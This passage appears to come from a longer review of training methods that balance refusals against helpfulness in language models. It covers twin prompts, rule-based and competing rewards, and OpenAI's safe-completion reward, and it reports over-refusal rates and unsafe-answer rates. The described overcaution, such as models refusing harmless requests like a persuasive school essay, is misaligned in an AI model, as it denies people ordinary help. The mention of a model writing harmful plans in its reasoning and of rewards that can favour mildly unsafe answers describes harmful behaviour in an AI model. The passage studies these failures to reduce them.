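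The improvement also didn't carry over to XSTest, where refusals barely changed. In one comparison, XSTest refusals fell from 15.2% to 5.2% when the researchers instead kept the general harmless prompts but replaced another model's answers with verified answers from Qwen itself. Unsafe answers rose slightly.

Twins can also introduce new cues. The generator's instructions called for harmless prompts that were factual or explanatory questions and harmful prompts that requested persuasion or incitement. The same generator produced the training and test pairs, so a model could do well on both by associating "write a compelling argument" with refusal. It might then refuse to help with a persuasive school essay about a new bus route. To prevent this, the developer would also need harmless requests for persuasion.

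The pipeline can also select by outcome unintentionally. To obtain refusals for the training data, López-Ávila and colleagues told the model to refuse and checked whether it had. In one build, the model did not refuse 8,009 harmful prompts (19.9%). The usual procedure discards these prompts, but they may be the ones on which the model most needs training. Retrying repeatedly with stronger instructions reduced the failures to 79.

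A similar check on the harmless side keeps a prompt only if the model answers it, which removes the harmless prompts that the model already refuses. In a separate batch of about 12,000 harmless prompts with alarming words, the check removed just 63, so it did little damage here. With a model that already refuses too much, it could remove many of the examples that the developer needs. (The contrastive training in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* uses the contrast between similar prompts differently, by separating them inside the model before it learns to refuse.)

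The study fine-tuned policies directly, without training a reward model. For the twins, it used a penalty that keeps the model's answers close to the original model's, so no refusal lost a comparison. The equivalent in preference data would be to include the same refusal as one of the two answers for each twin, and have it win for one twin and lose for the other.

### Scoring whatever the policy writes

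Stored pairs contain only the refusals that someone thought to include, whereas a reward that applies directly during reinforcement learning can penalise any refusal the policy invents. Mu and colleagues built such a reward from rules. A language model checks each answer for simple properties, such as an apology, a statement of inability, judgmental language or disallowed content. The total reward is

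R = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …,

where R_helpful is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, each φ is the estimated probability that the answer has a certain property, and each w is a learned weight. The rules depend on the prompt. On a harmful prompt, a short apology and a statement of inability are ideal. On a harmless one, they count against the answer.

The researchers chose the weights so that the better of two answers leads by at least one point. Once every pair meets this target, extra copies of a pair do not change the fit, apart from a small effect due to a penalty on large weights. The lead then depends on the rules rather than on how often refusals win in the sample, so outcome-dependent selection has much less influence than in a Bradley–Terry model.

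The table compares three policies of the same size. People judged the refusals of harmless prompts, and an automated check judged the answers to 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat.

| Reward | Harmless prompts refused | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 1.9% | 30.7% |
| With human safety comparisons, after the repair | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Helpfulness plus rules | 3.0% | 4.0% |

The rules removed most of the overrefusal, but the policy gave unsafe answers far more often than the one trained on human comparisons. In a smaller model, Mu and colleagues also added the rules to the reward model that overrated refusals. The share of harmless prompts that the policy did not refuse rose from 75% to 92%, while safe answers fell from 99% to 96%. (The appendix prints these two column headings the wrong way round, but the text confirms which is which.)

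The rules fill both the top left and the bottom right cell, but only if the developer assigns each prompt to the right row. OpenAI used an automated system for this, and its labels matched human labels for 85% of the prompts it marked as harmless and 90% of those it marked for a firm refusal. On the rest, the rules may have rewarded the wrong behaviour. The mix of prompts still matters. Mu and colleagues varied the ratio of prompts that should be refused to prompts that should be answered, and found a clear trade-off between safety and overrefusal.

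Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, split the reward differently. On harmful prompts, their model gets one reward for exploring harmful ideas in its reasoning, capped so that the exploration does not go too far, and another for a safe final answer. The idea is that a model can judge a request better after considering both harmful and innocent readings of it. On harmless prompts, the model gets a single reward for helpfulness, half of it from a judge that checks for refusals. Every refusal of a harmless prompt can therefore lose reward, which fills the bottom right cell.

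Kim and Kumar combined resistance to attacks and compliance with harmless-looking prompts into one score with a maximum of 1. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.930, compared with 0.892 for a version without the reward for harmful reasoning. Both versions used the same prompts and the same penalty for refusals, so the gain came from how the rewards were split rather than from making refusals lose. However, the rewarded model writes out harmful plans in its reasoning, which is a safety problem if users can read it. Kim and Kumar also chose the proportions of the training data themselves, making half the prompts harmful and taking a tenth of the harmless ones from OR-Bench.

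### Judging the answer instead of the request

All these methods depend on whether a prompt counts as harmful, and a small change in wording can alter that judgement. For example, OpenAI's o3, which had learned to refuse, answered a terse technical question about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance but refused a request for the same information that began "Tell me how to".

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method that OpenAI adopted for GPT-5, which rewards the answer according to its own content. One reward model scores safety, s, from 0 to 1, and another scores helpfulness, h, on the same scale. The total reward is

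r = h · s.

A dangerous answer with s = 0 gets no reward, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but gets little reward because h is low. A safe overview or a refusal with useful alternatives gets more than a bare refusal, so this reward also puts examples in the top right cell, where a bare refusal loses on a harmful prompt.

OpenAI compared this with training on refusals, using two models with the same architecture, the same amount of safety training and otherwise the same data. Human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, against 87% for the model trained on refusals. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%. The main results include helpfulness scores but no overrefusal rate, so they do not show how many mistaken refusals disappeared. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work on safe but informative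 answers, though its own method keeps the decision to refuse and adds explanations and alternatives.

On malicious prompts about illicit activities, the model trained with the new method gave unsafe answers slightly more often, though Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably less severe. The formula provides one possible explanation. Suppose a safe overview has h = 0.6 and s = 1, while a more specific answer that mildly violates the policy has h = 0.9 and s = 0.7. The specific answer wins by 0.63 to 0.60. If the safety model had scored the violation at 0.6, the overview would have won by 0.60 to 0.54.

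The developer therefore no longer has to set a ratio of winning to losing refusals, but the data behind the two reward models can still be selective. If the safety model's training examples of violations are mostly extreme, for instance because testers flagged only the worst answers, it may score mild violations too leniently. Correcting this would require adding answers that are only slightly too specific, each labeled for how much harm the extra detail could do, rather than more bare refusals.
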